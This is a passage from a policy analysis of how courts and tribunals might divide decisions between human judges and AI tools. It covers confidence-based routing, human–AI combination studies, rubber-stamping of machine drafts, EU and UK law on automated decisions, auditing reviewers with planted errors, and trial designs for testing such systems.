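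The forecast probably added so little because the only forecasts left to show after routing were between about 33% and 69%, which are too uncertain to help a fact-checker much. Other kinds of help, such as a list of relevant pages, might still benefit a judge with a difficult claim, even if the machine's forecast is 50%.

If a court requires a human to make every decision, the forecast is still useful, because it raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points. The fifth design, which reduced the forecast to three levels, worked just as well as showing exact percentages. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the highest accuracy possible from combining people's own estimates with the machine's was 75.3%, hardly better than routing.

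The people in the experiment were amateurs who spent about 45 seconds on each statement, and nobody's income depended on the answer. They were looking for facts available on a public website. A judge who holds a hearing can get evidence that no machine had, which should make human decisions more valuable than they were in the experiment.

With a newer model, routing adds little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues combined their curve with forecasts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone got 86.4% of the statements right. The best routing rule would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Showing people the forecasts and letting them decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Nobody tested the newer model with real participants, so the estimates involving people assume that they would treat its forecasts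 the way they treated GPT-4o's.

The true accuracy may be higher still, because when the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes by hand, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. The tribunal would have the same problem with its panel's answers.

### Why people did worse than the forecast they could see

A perfectly rational person who sees a calibrated forecast can't do worse on average than the forecast, because she can repeat it. If judges were perfectly rational, a court would never need to automate decisions to improve accuracy, because it could show judges the forecast and let them improve on it when they knew better.

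The participants adjusted their answers too little towards the machine's forecast, mostly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the machine's forecast properly would have added only 0.1.

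They also put in less effort when the machine's confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the forecast was 100% than when it was 50%. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements when they could see a forecast and 69% when they couldn't. The reduced effort made their own judgments only modestly worse, mostly on statements that the machine rated as false.

Professionals seem to make different mistakes from amateurs. In a 2023 experiment that Agarwal and colleagues use for comparison, radiologists assessed the same cases with and without a machine's forecast. They judged the strength of their own evidence fairly well but gave far too little weight to the machine's forecast. Based on the estimated weights, a forecast of 90% would move a radiologist with no opinion of her own only to about 64%, compared with about 85% for the amateurs. In some cases, the radiologists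 were more accurate without the forecast.

One possible explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Judges may be more like the radiologists than the amateurs. If so, warning them against overconfidence wouldn't address the problem, and a court couldn't assume they would defer to a machine, since the radiologists gave the machine's advice too little weight.

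### Do combinations usually beat the better of the two?

The result of the experiment on Wikipedia statements fits a wider pattern, though one experiment can't settle how courts should use machines. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from studies that measured people alone, machines alone and the two together (106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, 2024). Combinations did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan reports that they tended to do worse than the better one on decisions and showed more promise on creative work. Combinations did well where people alone were better than the machine.

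Most of those machines were older predictive tools. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could pool results from very different tasks.

| Combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
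| The better of people or machine alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So a court that only compares its judges with and without a tool will probably find an improvement, and may never notice that the machine alone would have done better still. Most researchers also leave out a result for the machine alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 review included one.

The second row is a demanding standard, because a court may not know beforehand which of the two is better. In small experiments, the better performer has often also been a bit lucky, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, but its losses seem too consistent to dismiss.

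The 2026 review also found better results where people and machines divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. This supports separating their work, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the review, and people checked only 30 papers at each step.

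In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 studies behind it and found that the typical participant did 30 tasks in one sitting, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten of the studies gave any such feedback. Without practice or feedback, people have no way to learn when to trust the machine.

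When people got feedback, combinations of human and machine did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12. Without feedback, they did worse by 0.17. When the machine also gave explanations, combinations were ahead by 0.30 with feedback and behind by 0.31 without it. The positive figures are uncertain enough that the true effects could be zero, and no study had deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

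The fact-checking experiment gives some reason to doubt that feedback is enough, because its participants saw the right answer after every statement and still did worse than the machine's forecasts. They got no explanations, though, so the experiment doesn't test the more promising combination of feedback and explanations. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, courts would struggle to benefit, because judges rarely learn whether their decisions were correct. A tribunal would have to create feedback by sending its judges the panel's answers on some of the claims they had decided.

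A system can also route parts of a claim instead of the whole. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried this on reviews of about 3,400 papers from a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness, and a rule chose a few of those aspects for a human to rate as well. In the simplest version of the rule, an aspect goes to a human if it matters a lot to the final score and the model's rating leaves it uncertain. With 20–30% of the human ratings, the system predicted the final scores about as well as it did with all of them.

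In the cleaner's claim, this would mean asking a person only whether two hours at work break the four weeks, and leaving the dates to the machine. This could save reviewers a lot of time. But the experiment tested the system against human reviewers' scores, so it shows only that the system can imitate a full human review with less human work, and the reviewers may have been wrong. The method also needs a list of aspects fixed in advance, a difficulty that also arises in splitting a case into stages.

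### A confident forecast doesn't settle the decision

In the tribunal's claims, the machine's answer is also the decision, since the claimant either qualifies or doesn't. A bail decision needs more than the machine's forecast, because even a correct forecast doesn't show whether bail would help.

Imai and colleagues designed their "triage score" to address this problem. The score considers what a defendant would do both with and without bail, while an ordinary risk score considers only what he would do if released. If a court automatically imposed cash bail whenever a machine predicted a new arrest with 95% confidence, it might demand money from people whose behavior bail would not change. Despite its name, the triage score does not sort cases between humans and machines.

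The researchers tested the idea in a randomised trial of the PSA, the points-based bail score, in four Utah counties. Unlike in Dane County, there was no hearing. A judge made the first bail decision online, using the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer and any criminal records the judge chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, the file also included the PSA. The researchers obtained the same papers as the judge, which makes their estimates of what would have happened under a different decision more plausible.

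Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Even with the PSA, they demanded cash against its recommendation in 46.1% of all cases. A court that followed the PSA automatically in high-confidence cases would therefore have changed far more decisions than one that only showed it to judges.

Whether the change would be an improvement depends on what the court values. Imai and colleagues repeated their comparison with many different weights on cash bail, a new arrest, and regret at having detained someone needlessly. Decisions made with the PSA were better over a wider range of weights when cash bail counted more heavily, and for some weights there was no clear winner. Neither the trial nor a routing threshold can settle which weights are right, but anyone who sets a threshold without discussing them is in effect choosing some by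 accident. So far the triage score is a method for evaluating decisions, and nobody has built one for a court to use.

### When the human decides what to hand over

A person can also do the routing. An intake officer could look at each claim and decide whether to keep it or give it to the machine, without reviewing what the machine then does. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, studied this kind of handoff with mathematics and simulations, but not with real people. They assume that the officer can't tell some claims apart, so she has to treat those claims the same way.

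Suppose she can see from the employer's records that 1,000 claimants worked a shift during their illness, but not how long they stayed. In 700 of these claims the person worked the whole shift, and the machine gets 14 wrong. In the other 300 the person went home early, like the cleaner, and the machine gets 120 wrong. The human would get 10% of each group wrong, or 100 in all. The machine would make 134 errors on the full 1,000, so the officer keeps them all. If she could tell the two groups apart, she would hand over the 700 and keep the 300, which would reduce the errors to 44.

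The machine might be able to tell the cases apart if it has read page 31, which is a reason to route them by its confidence. But the officer may have information the machine lacks, for example that a certain employer's records are unreliable. Either one will sort cases badly when the important difference lies in information only the other has.

Greenwood and colleagues also show that the most accurate machine isn't always the best one to delegate to. Suppose the tribunal could use a second machine that gets only 60 of the 6,000 confident claims wrong but 1,600 of the other 4,000. Alone, it would make 1,660 errors, more than twice as many as the first. With routing, though, total errors would fall from 640 to 520, because a human would decide the other 4,000 claims. The risk is that any of those 4,000 that passed the threshold by mistake would go to a machine that gets 40% of them wrong.

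A designer can't just train the machine on the claims people hand over today, because a better machine will change which claims they hand over. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. In their simulations, repeatedly retraining the machine on the cases people gave it didn't always find the best design but often came quite close. A tribunal that tests the machine by itself, or on last year's handoffs, may therefore not learn how well people and the machine will work together.

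### Different judges for similar people

Suppose two cleaners with the same illness and the same two-hour shift claim the payment. One writes a clear letter, and the machine's confidence is 96%. The other writes a muddled letter, and the machine's confidence is 94%. The machine decides the first claim, while the second goes to a person. This looks like a plain breach of the principle that courts should treat like cases alike.

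Courts already send similar cases to different judges, some much harsher than others, but random assignment puts nobody in particular at a disadvantage. A machine's confidence, by contrast, may depend on how well a claimant writes, whether she has a lawyer and how many people like her were in the training data, so the same groups could keep being sent to a human and waiting longer. Whether that harms them depends on how the humans decide. A tribunal can check this by comparing outcomes for claims just above and just below the confidence threshold. If the share of claimants who get paid changes sharply there, it matters who decides, and the objection is strong. If it doesn't, the remaining differences are mostly in waiting time and the chance to be heard.

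The threshold also takes no account of the stakes. A close dispute over £40 goes to a judge, while a machine refuses a claim that is clearly outside the rules, even if the woman who made it will lose her home without the money. Sending her claim to the judge instead would make an error more likely, because the judge makes three times as many errors as the machine on claims like hers. The tribunal would do better to use a paired decision for these few high-stakes claims.

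The tribunal could also combine routing with the earlier rule that only a human may refuse a claim. Suppose 2,000 of the machine's 6,000 confident answers are refusals, and 80 of those are wrong. If the tribunal sends all 2,000 to the human and she gets 9% wrong, she will wrongly refuse about 7 people and wrongly pay about 173. Total errors rise from 640 to 740 and hearings from 4,000 to 6,000, but 73 more people who deserve the money receive it. The tribunal should accept this if it thinks a wrongful refusal is several times as bad as a wrongful payment, but not if it counts them equally.

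The hardest objection to answer is that people can't foresee who will judge them. Germany's constitution gives everyone a right to their lawful judge, and German courts fix in advance how they will allocate cases, so that nobody can pick a judge to suit the result. A published threshold meets part of this demand, since it applies to everyone. But neither the cleaner nor her lawyer can work out how confident the machine will be in her case before she files. The supplier can also move thousands of people between human and machine judges with a software update that no court approved.

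Some people will learn to influence the machine's confidence. If an odd remark in a letter lowers it, lawyers who want a human judge will add such remarks, and claimants without lawyers won't know to do the same. The tribunal could limit this by keeping the same version of the machine for a fixed period and recording each claim's confidence before anyone looks at the answer.

It could also let people choose. If a random tenth of the 6,000 confident claimants asked for a human, there would be 600 more hearings and about 36 more errors, bringing total errors to 676. That is a modest drawback if anyone who objects to a machine can avoid it. The offer would have to come before the decision, in words the cleaner understands. An offer made afterwards is an appeal, and most of those who take it up will be people the machine has refused.

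## Checking that the human judge still decides

A judge who gets a score or a draft from a machine is supposed to reject it when it is wrong. Rubber-stamping, or formally approving the output without really reviewing it, removes that protection. A court can slide into this while everybody follows the rules, and the signed rulings will look much as they did before.

### How review turns into approval

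Suppose a judge at the invented tribunal used to decide eight claims a day and now gets a machine draft with each one. She works faster, so the tribunal raises her target to 20 a day, which leaves her about 20 minutes for each claim. The cleaner's file runs to 40 pages. At first she reads the file and then the draft. Later she reads the draft and the pages it cites, and on a bad afternoon she reads only the draft. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, sees similar pressure on the people who oversee Gmail's spam protection, who he says "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

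The judge also learns from experience to trust the machine. If 8% of its drafts are wrong, she has a 43% chance of checking ten in a row and finding no errors. If only 1% were wrong, she would have to check 69 to have an even chance of finding one. Checking less is a reasonable response to such a record, so judges may well review drafts less carefully as the machine becomes more accurate.

Even people who mean to check become less attentive. In experiments on automation, people who monitored a reliable system got worse at noticing its failures over time, especially when they had other work to do. Some looked at information that contradicted the system and didn't take it in. A judge with hearings to prepare could have page 31 open on her screen and still approve the refusal. It's unclear how quickly that would happen to a judge, since most of these experiments involved people operating equipment.

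Reviewers can also lose the skill their review depends on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth also depends partly on perception, and a judge's ability to weigh evidence may last longer. If that ability did fade, a court would find it harder to notice, because it doesn't count the arguments its judges miss.

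Fear of blame also encourages judges to defer to the machine. A judge who turns out to be wrong can blame the machine if she followed it, but not if she overrode it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes an extreme case from the US Navy. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. The crew lost track of which station was steering, and the ship hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

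These pressures may affect police in Spain, who use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software turns the answers into a risk level, and the officer can change it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases. This could mean that officers accept the level without checking it, but they might have chosen the same level in most of those cases on their own.

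### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as where the person explicitly consents or a law authorises the process and includes safeguards. (Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.)

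Read literally, the word "solely" would let a tribunal escape Article 22 by having an official click "approve". Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities rules this out by requiring that the human's involvement be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard is sensible, but it concerns what the reviewer could do. A judge always has the authority to change a draft, and usually the competence, even if she hasn't read the file.

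In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered how a score was used in practice. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, the agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step counted, Article 22 could miss both the agency, which didn't make the loan, and the bank, where a human had signed.

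If an outside company scored the tribunal's claims and officials refused nearly every claim below a certain score, then by the same reasoning the score could be the decision, even if a human signed every refusal. SCHUFA concerned private lending, so courts will have to settle in later cases how far the reasoning extends to public bodies.

The court also left open what counts as "strongly." Counting how often a judge agrees with the score won't settle this, because the judge may well have reached the same answer without it, as the Dane County bail trial showed.

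The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits many more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people are told about them and can make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, remain under tighter limits. The cleaner's claim rests on a doctor's letter, so a British tribunal probably couldn't let a machine decide it alone under the looser rules.

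Both the EU and the UK now have a legal standard that a human who merely approves machine outputs should fail. Neither has set a minimum time per file or a minimum override rate (the share of machine outputs that the human changes or rejects), and it is hard to see how a legislature could choose either sensibly. So a court has to produce its own evidence that the human involvement is real.

### What a litigant can do about it

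A litigant in the United States tried to sue a state judge for relying "wholly" on AI in his case. In August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, federal judge Gloria Navarro ruled that he couldn't, because judicial immunity protects judges from civil liability for their judicial acts.

According to Reason, the litigant argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates an entire decision acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction, which would also remove her immunity. Navarro rejected both arguments because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute centred on a case before the judge being sued, and the litigant didn't allege that anything had happened outside her chambers. He also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro took the litigant's allegations as true to decide whether he could sue, but nobody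 has proved them.

Judicial immunity depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not how well or honestly she performed it. It covers even malicious rulings, so it was always likely to cover reliance on AI. Such broad protection makes sense because if every disappointed litigant could sue, judges might start deciding cases to avoid lawsuits.

The litigant can still appeal, complain to the state's disciplinary body, or ask a higher court for an order such as a writ of mandamus, which commands an official to do her duty. But an appeal court mainly reviews the ruling, and a machine-written ruling with sound reasons might survive even if no human had considered the case. A disciplinary complaint needs evidence, which litigants rarely have. The Los Angeles court's policy may not even require judges to disclose that a machine wrote the first draft. These remedies work much better when the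 machine has made an embarrassing mistake, such as inventing a precedent, than when a judge has stopped reading without anyone noticing.

### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to worries about a machine by requiring a human to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also make flawed tools look acceptable, because people assume a human will catch the mistakes. An agency can then buy a tool it would never have trusted without oversight, and when the tool causes harm, both the agency and the supplier can blame the human overseer.

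Green wants institutions to take over this responsibility, in two stages. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The tribunal would have to show that judges with 20 minutes per file catch wrong drafts, not just that a judge reviews every draft.

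A critic could reply that nobody demands such evidence from human judges before they start deciding cases. The human in the invented tribunal makes more errors than the machine, so waiting for proof could also lead to more wrong decisions. Public review may become another rubber stamp, based on a long document that the supplier helped to write and few people read. An untested human check can also be better than none.

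Michigan's experience offers some support for that last reply. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't monitor, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the fraud findings made without a human were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to human review. Even if the reviewers did help, nearly half of the findings they reviewed were still wrong. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination, which is the kind of remedy Green distrusts.

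Green seems right that a tribunal that advertises human review as its safeguard should have to show that the review catches errors. It can gather this evidence in a small trial while the old procedure continues for everyone else, so the requirement needn't delay useful tools for long.

Crootof and colleagues think that lawmakers go wrong earlier, by adding a human without specifying the human's role. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after an old habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's poor grasp of context and expect the strengths of both, overlooking the weaknesses that the combination creates, such as poor handovers and fading attention. Crootof and colleagues describe nine roles a human might have, and the table applies them to the tribunal.

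| Role | What the judge would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that page 31 changes the answer |
| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | Explain the refusal to the cleaner |
| Dignitary | Treat the cleaner as a person rather than a record |
| Accountability | Answer for the ruling |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of AI |
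| Friction | Slow down the flow of decisions |
| Warm body | Keep her job |
| Interface | Help the cleaner deal with the system |

These roles need different powers. A judge who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A judge who only explains refusals must understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. A judge who absorbs the blame only has to be there. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the people who designed and bought it. A judge who signs 20 drafts a day could easily end up in this position.

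They want lawmakers to specify the human's role, or to make whoever runs the system specify it. Those who describe the role accurately might get lighter supervision, and those who refuse could face fines. Lawmakers should then regulate the whole system around the human. American railway rules already do this for certain automated train controls. Designers must allow for people's limited memory and capacity to process information, and must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time so that she doesn't lose track of what is happening. A court could similarly limit how many drafts a judge may receive in a day.

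One objection to calling a judge an "error corrector" is that her role is to decide the case, and the label makes her part of the machine's quality control. This has some force when a court gives her a draft and expects her to decide independently. But a court that leaves her role vague can claim that she decides the case while giving her only the resources to check the draft. If the court wants her to decide, it should let her form a view before she sees the draft, and if it wants her to check the draft, it should find out how well she does that.

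Another danger is that a tribunal will choose whichever role is easiest to fulfil. It could say that its judges are there to explain decisions, and then nobody could fault them for catching few errors. That statement would at least be honest, and claimants and legislators could object to it.

### A thin review can still look fair

A court is unlikely to learn from public opinion that its judges have stopped reviewing. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people to rate the fairness of procedures for directing police patrols, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with towns. They compared four procedures: a human deciding alone, a human using the machine's assessment as extra information, a human mostly relying on that assessment, and the machine deciding alone. Participants didn't know how any particular case turned out.

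People rated decisions as fairest when a human used the machine as extra information, and least fair when the machine decided alone. Ratings fell in between when a human did everything or a machine did most of the work, and people didn't seem to care much which of the two it was. Perceived fairness therefore doesn't simply rise with the human's share of the work. Part of the pattern came from participants' beliefs that some procedures were more likely to get the right answer.

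None of these were judicial decisions, but the later experiments by Chen and colleagues found that participants were similarly indifferent to how closely a human reviews sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions.

Good reasons can also make a machine's decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested 4,250 people on three kinds of public decision and found that reasons specific to the individual case largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between machine and human decisions. Such reasons are useful to the cleaner because she can dispute them. But a language model can write them for every claim, so their presence is not evidence that a human has considered her claim.

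### Auditing the judge's review

To check whether its judges still decide, a court can start with the records it already has. The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but also the easiest to misread, because two judges with the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors. The tribunal's machine is wrong on 8% of claims, so a perfect reviewer would override it 8% of the time and leave no errors. Another judge might override 8% of drafts at random. Out of 10,000 drafts, she would correct 64 of the 800 wrong ones and make 736 right ones wrong, leaving 1,472 errors.

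A low override rate is also hard to interpret. If the machine were wrong on only 1% of claims, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of its drafts, but so might a judge who never opened a file. Spanish police officers kept 95% of VioGén's risk levels, and that figure alone doesn't show how carefully they checked them. Green also warns against treating overrides as evidence that oversight works, because people often override a machine when it is right.

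The override rate is more useful when calculated separately for each type of case. Suppose the tribunal's panel finds that the machine gets 15% of claims with handwritten letters wrong, and the judges override only 1% of its drafts for those claims. Even if every override is correct, the judges are missing at least 14 of every 15 errors. The overall rate would hide this if handwritten letters were uncommon.

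The time a judge spends on a file can show that she didn't review it properly. Nobody reads the cleaner's 40 pages in three minutes, so a judge who approves the draft after three minutes has relied on the draft. A longer time is weaker evidence, because the file may have been open while she was at lunch. If the tribunal sets a minimum time, judges will learn to leave files open, so it should use the times to find overloaded judges, not as a target.

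The tribunal could also ask for a reason when a judge agrees with the machine, so that agreeing isn't easier than disagreeing. An auditor learns nothing from "I agree with the draft", so it would be better to ask the judge what counts most strongly against the result, with a page number. In the cleaner's case, she would have to look for something like page 31 to answer. An auditor can then check a sample for answers repeated word for word. A judge could also have a machine write these answers, so the tribunal still needs a test in which it already knows what she should find.

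For that test, the tribunal plants errors in some drafts. It takes old claims for which its careful panel has settled the right answer, changes the names, and gives each one a draft with a known mistake. The mistake may be a wrong date, a misreading of the law, or a missing fact, such as the cleaner's early departure. The tribunal mixes these files into the judges' ordinary work. Judges should know that the programme exists, but not which files belong to it, and the software must stop any ruling on a planted file from reaching a real person.

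Suppose the tribunal plants 200 errors and the judges catch 120, or 60%. Another 200 files would have given a somewhat different figure, so the tribunal should calculate a 95% interval:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

The judges' true catch rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between about 53% and 67%. They are clearly not just signing off on the machine's decisions, but they miss roughly two errors in five. If real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, between about 264 and 376 of the machine's 800 errors would remain after the review.

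The average can hide a serious weakness, such as a failure to notice what the draft leaves out. Suppose the tribunal planted 100 false statements and 100 omissions, and the judges caught 85 of the false statements but only 35 of the omissions. If the tribunal had planted only false statements like wrong dates, the review would have looked much better than it was. The tribunal should therefore model its planted errors on ones the machine has made.

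The audit also has to count how often judges wrongly change correct drafts. Suppose it includes 200 correct drafts and the judges wrongly change six, or 3%. Applied to all 10,000 claims, the review would correct 480 of the machine's 800 errors and create 276 new ones, leaving 596. But with only 200 correct drafts, the 95% interval around 3% runs from about 1% to 6%. At 5.2%, the judges would create as many errors as they corrected, so the tribunal couldn't rule out that the review achieves nothing. With 1,000 correct drafts and 30 wrongly changed, the interval would narrow to about 2% to 4%, and the tribunal could be fairly confident that the review helps.

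These results are much more reliable for the arrangement as a whole than for any one judge. If ten judges share the 200 planted errors, each sees 20. A judge who catches 12 has a rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%, far too wide to justify discipline. Punishing judges for missed errors would also encourage them to change drafts just to be safe. The tribunal should first see whether judges catch more errors when they get ten files a day instead of 20. If they still miss most omissions, the tribunal should stop telling claimants that a judge has checked everything.

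To keep judges in practice, the tribunal could have them decide a random tenth of their claims without the machine's help. It can record the machine's answers to those claims without showing them to anyone, then measure how often the judges and the machine differ when neither influences the other. If they differ on 12% of the unaided claims but judges override only 2% of the drafts, the drafts are changing what judges decide. The planted errors and the correct drafts help show whether the change is for the better.

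## Testing a division of labour before relying on it

An audit with planted errors measures how well judges review the machine's drafts. It can't show whether the tribunal should use drafts at all, because appeals or confidence routing might leave fewer people with the wrong answer. To find out, the tribunal has to try more than one arrangement on real claims, and some claimants will get a worse arrangement than others.

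### Trial and error on other people's cases

Re and Solow-Niederman think courts can't reliably know the right balance of human and machine work until they have tried various combinations. But they also think this trial and error may be ethically unacceptable when something like a person's liberty is at stake. A defendant jailed for a month because his county was testing a bad design gains nothing from what the county learned. The public may also lose faith in the courts if it sees them make bad decisions while working toward a better system.

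Their partial answer is to keep the experiments small. A court could begin with low-stakes cases, perhaps only where the litigants agree. It could give each new process an expiry date and decide in advance how to measure its success.

Two other publications also favour low-stakes uses of AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges but It Can't Replace Them Yet* suggests trying AI judges in minor cases if all the parties consent. Its author, who was about to contest a traffic ticket, would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". For criminal justice, the Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) recommends using AI in the lowest-risk settings and decisions. It advises keeping AI out of jails and police lockups, or at least limiting it there to jobs such as speeding up intake.

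This protects people during the test, but small cases may be a poor guide to serious ones. Some findings probably carry over. If judges stop reading files because the drafts are nearly always right, they may well do the same in serious cases with equally reliable drafts. Accuracy is much less likely to carry over, because a murder trial has disputed witnesses and well-prepared lawyers, and the parties have far more reason to search for wording that sways the AI. Results can differ even between courts that do the same job, as they did between the bail courts in Dane County and Utah.

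Relying on consent creates another problem, because people who agree to a machine judge may have unusual cases. Suppose a fifth of the invented tribunal's claimants agree, mostly those with simple claims, and the machine gets 3% of their claims wrong. If it would get 9.25% of the others wrong, its error rate across all claimants would be 8%. A tribunal that extended the machine to everyone because of the 3% figure would then have more than twice the error rate it expected. The tribunal could compare human and machine fairly by randomly assigning the volunteers to one or the other, but the result would still apply only to people like them.

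Expiry dates are useful, but it is hard to decide how soon they should fall. Re and Solow-Niederman point out that fast progress in AI favours frequent change and reassessment, while people who need to know where they stand under the law would prefer fewer changes. A claimant who is assigned a machine in March, a judge with a draft in June and a paired decision in September could reasonably be confused about the rules.

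### Running the machine silently

A court can test a machine in a silent run before anyone's case depends on it. Human judges decide every claim as usual, and the machine records its own answers where no one at the court can see them. A panel later compares the two answers to each claim carefully, without knowing which came from the machine.

The safest way to collect evidence about grave cases is to have the machine answer the same question as the judge without using its answer, so that even in a murder trial it does not affect the defendant. The results show how often the machine is wrong, on which kinds of case, and how often it makes the same mistakes as the judge. RSI, an organisation that works on dispute resolution in courts, summarises reports that call for comprehensive evaluation before any use of AI in justice settings, with trial runs on representative real-world data as the minimum.

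New cases are better than old ones, because a language model may have been trained on a published ruling and could be reproducing it. Even with new cases, the machine gains a subtler advantage from working beside a judge. If the judge asks the cleaner what happened on day 20 and she explains that she went home ill, her answer goes into the record, and the machine can use it. Once the machine decides alone, there may be nobody to ask the question, in which case the silent run would have overstated the machine's accuracy.

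People will also behave differently when they know that a machine is deciding. Blass argues in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that researchers overlook this when they study whether machines can reproduce the present system's reasoning and outcomes. Claimants might write longer letters, or lawyers might settle cases they would have taken to a human judge. A silent run can't detect these changes because nobody has a reason to adapt to a machine whose answers don't count.

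Nor can it show how judges would react to the machine's output. For that, some of them have to see it.

### Randomising cases or judges

The tribunal should compare judges who receive drafts both with judges working as they do now and with judges given other help for the same money. The $314,000 that Los Angeles is spending on its pilot, for example, could have paid for more research attorneys. Even if a drafting tool improves on the work of an overworked judge, a judge with more help might do at least as well. The tribunal should also record the machine's own answers throughout, so that it can tell whether the judge and the machine together do better than the machine alone.

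The next choice is whether to randomise cases or judges. Randomising cases means each judge gets a draft with about half her claims. The same judges handle both groups, so differences between judges don't distort the comparison, but what a judge learns from the drafts may affect how she decides the other claims. In Dane County, the Commissioner thought he had learned to guess some of the scores he couldn't see.

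If the tribunal randomly chooses which judges get drafts, the other judges learn nothing from the drafts, but the tribunal gets much less information from the same number of claims. Suppose ten judges hear 640 claims each, and claims decided by the same judge are slightly more alike than others, with a correlation of 0.01. By the standard correction, those 6,400 claims give only about as much information as 870 independent ones. The tribunal might also happen to give drafts to its five best judges, and having the same judges hear more claims wouldn't correct that.

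A compromise is to have every judge work some months with drafts and some without, in a random order. The tribunal can then compare each judge's work with and without drafts. Some of what a judge learns from the drafts will carry over into the months without them, so the tribunal could ignore the first week or two after each switch.

Judges need practice with the machine before the test begins. Crootof notes that people learn when to trust a machine through repeated experience. Judges therefore need to see the machine fail often enough to learn its weaknesses, without those failures harming litigants. Old case files with planted errors could provide that experience. Without this practice, the test would partly measure how judges behave in their first weeks with an unfamiliar tool.

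### When the decision hides the outcome

The tribunal's panel can reread refused claims as well as paid ones. A bail court can't check all its decisions this way, because nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. If a defendant pays cash bail and returns, the court can't tell whether they would have returned without money at stake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

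The same problem arises outside courts. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that wanted to automate decisions about very small loans. When the model rejected someone whom a loan officer had accepted, the company could check the repayment record to see which of them was right. It couldn't do this for people whom the model accepted but the officer had rejected, because they had never received loans.

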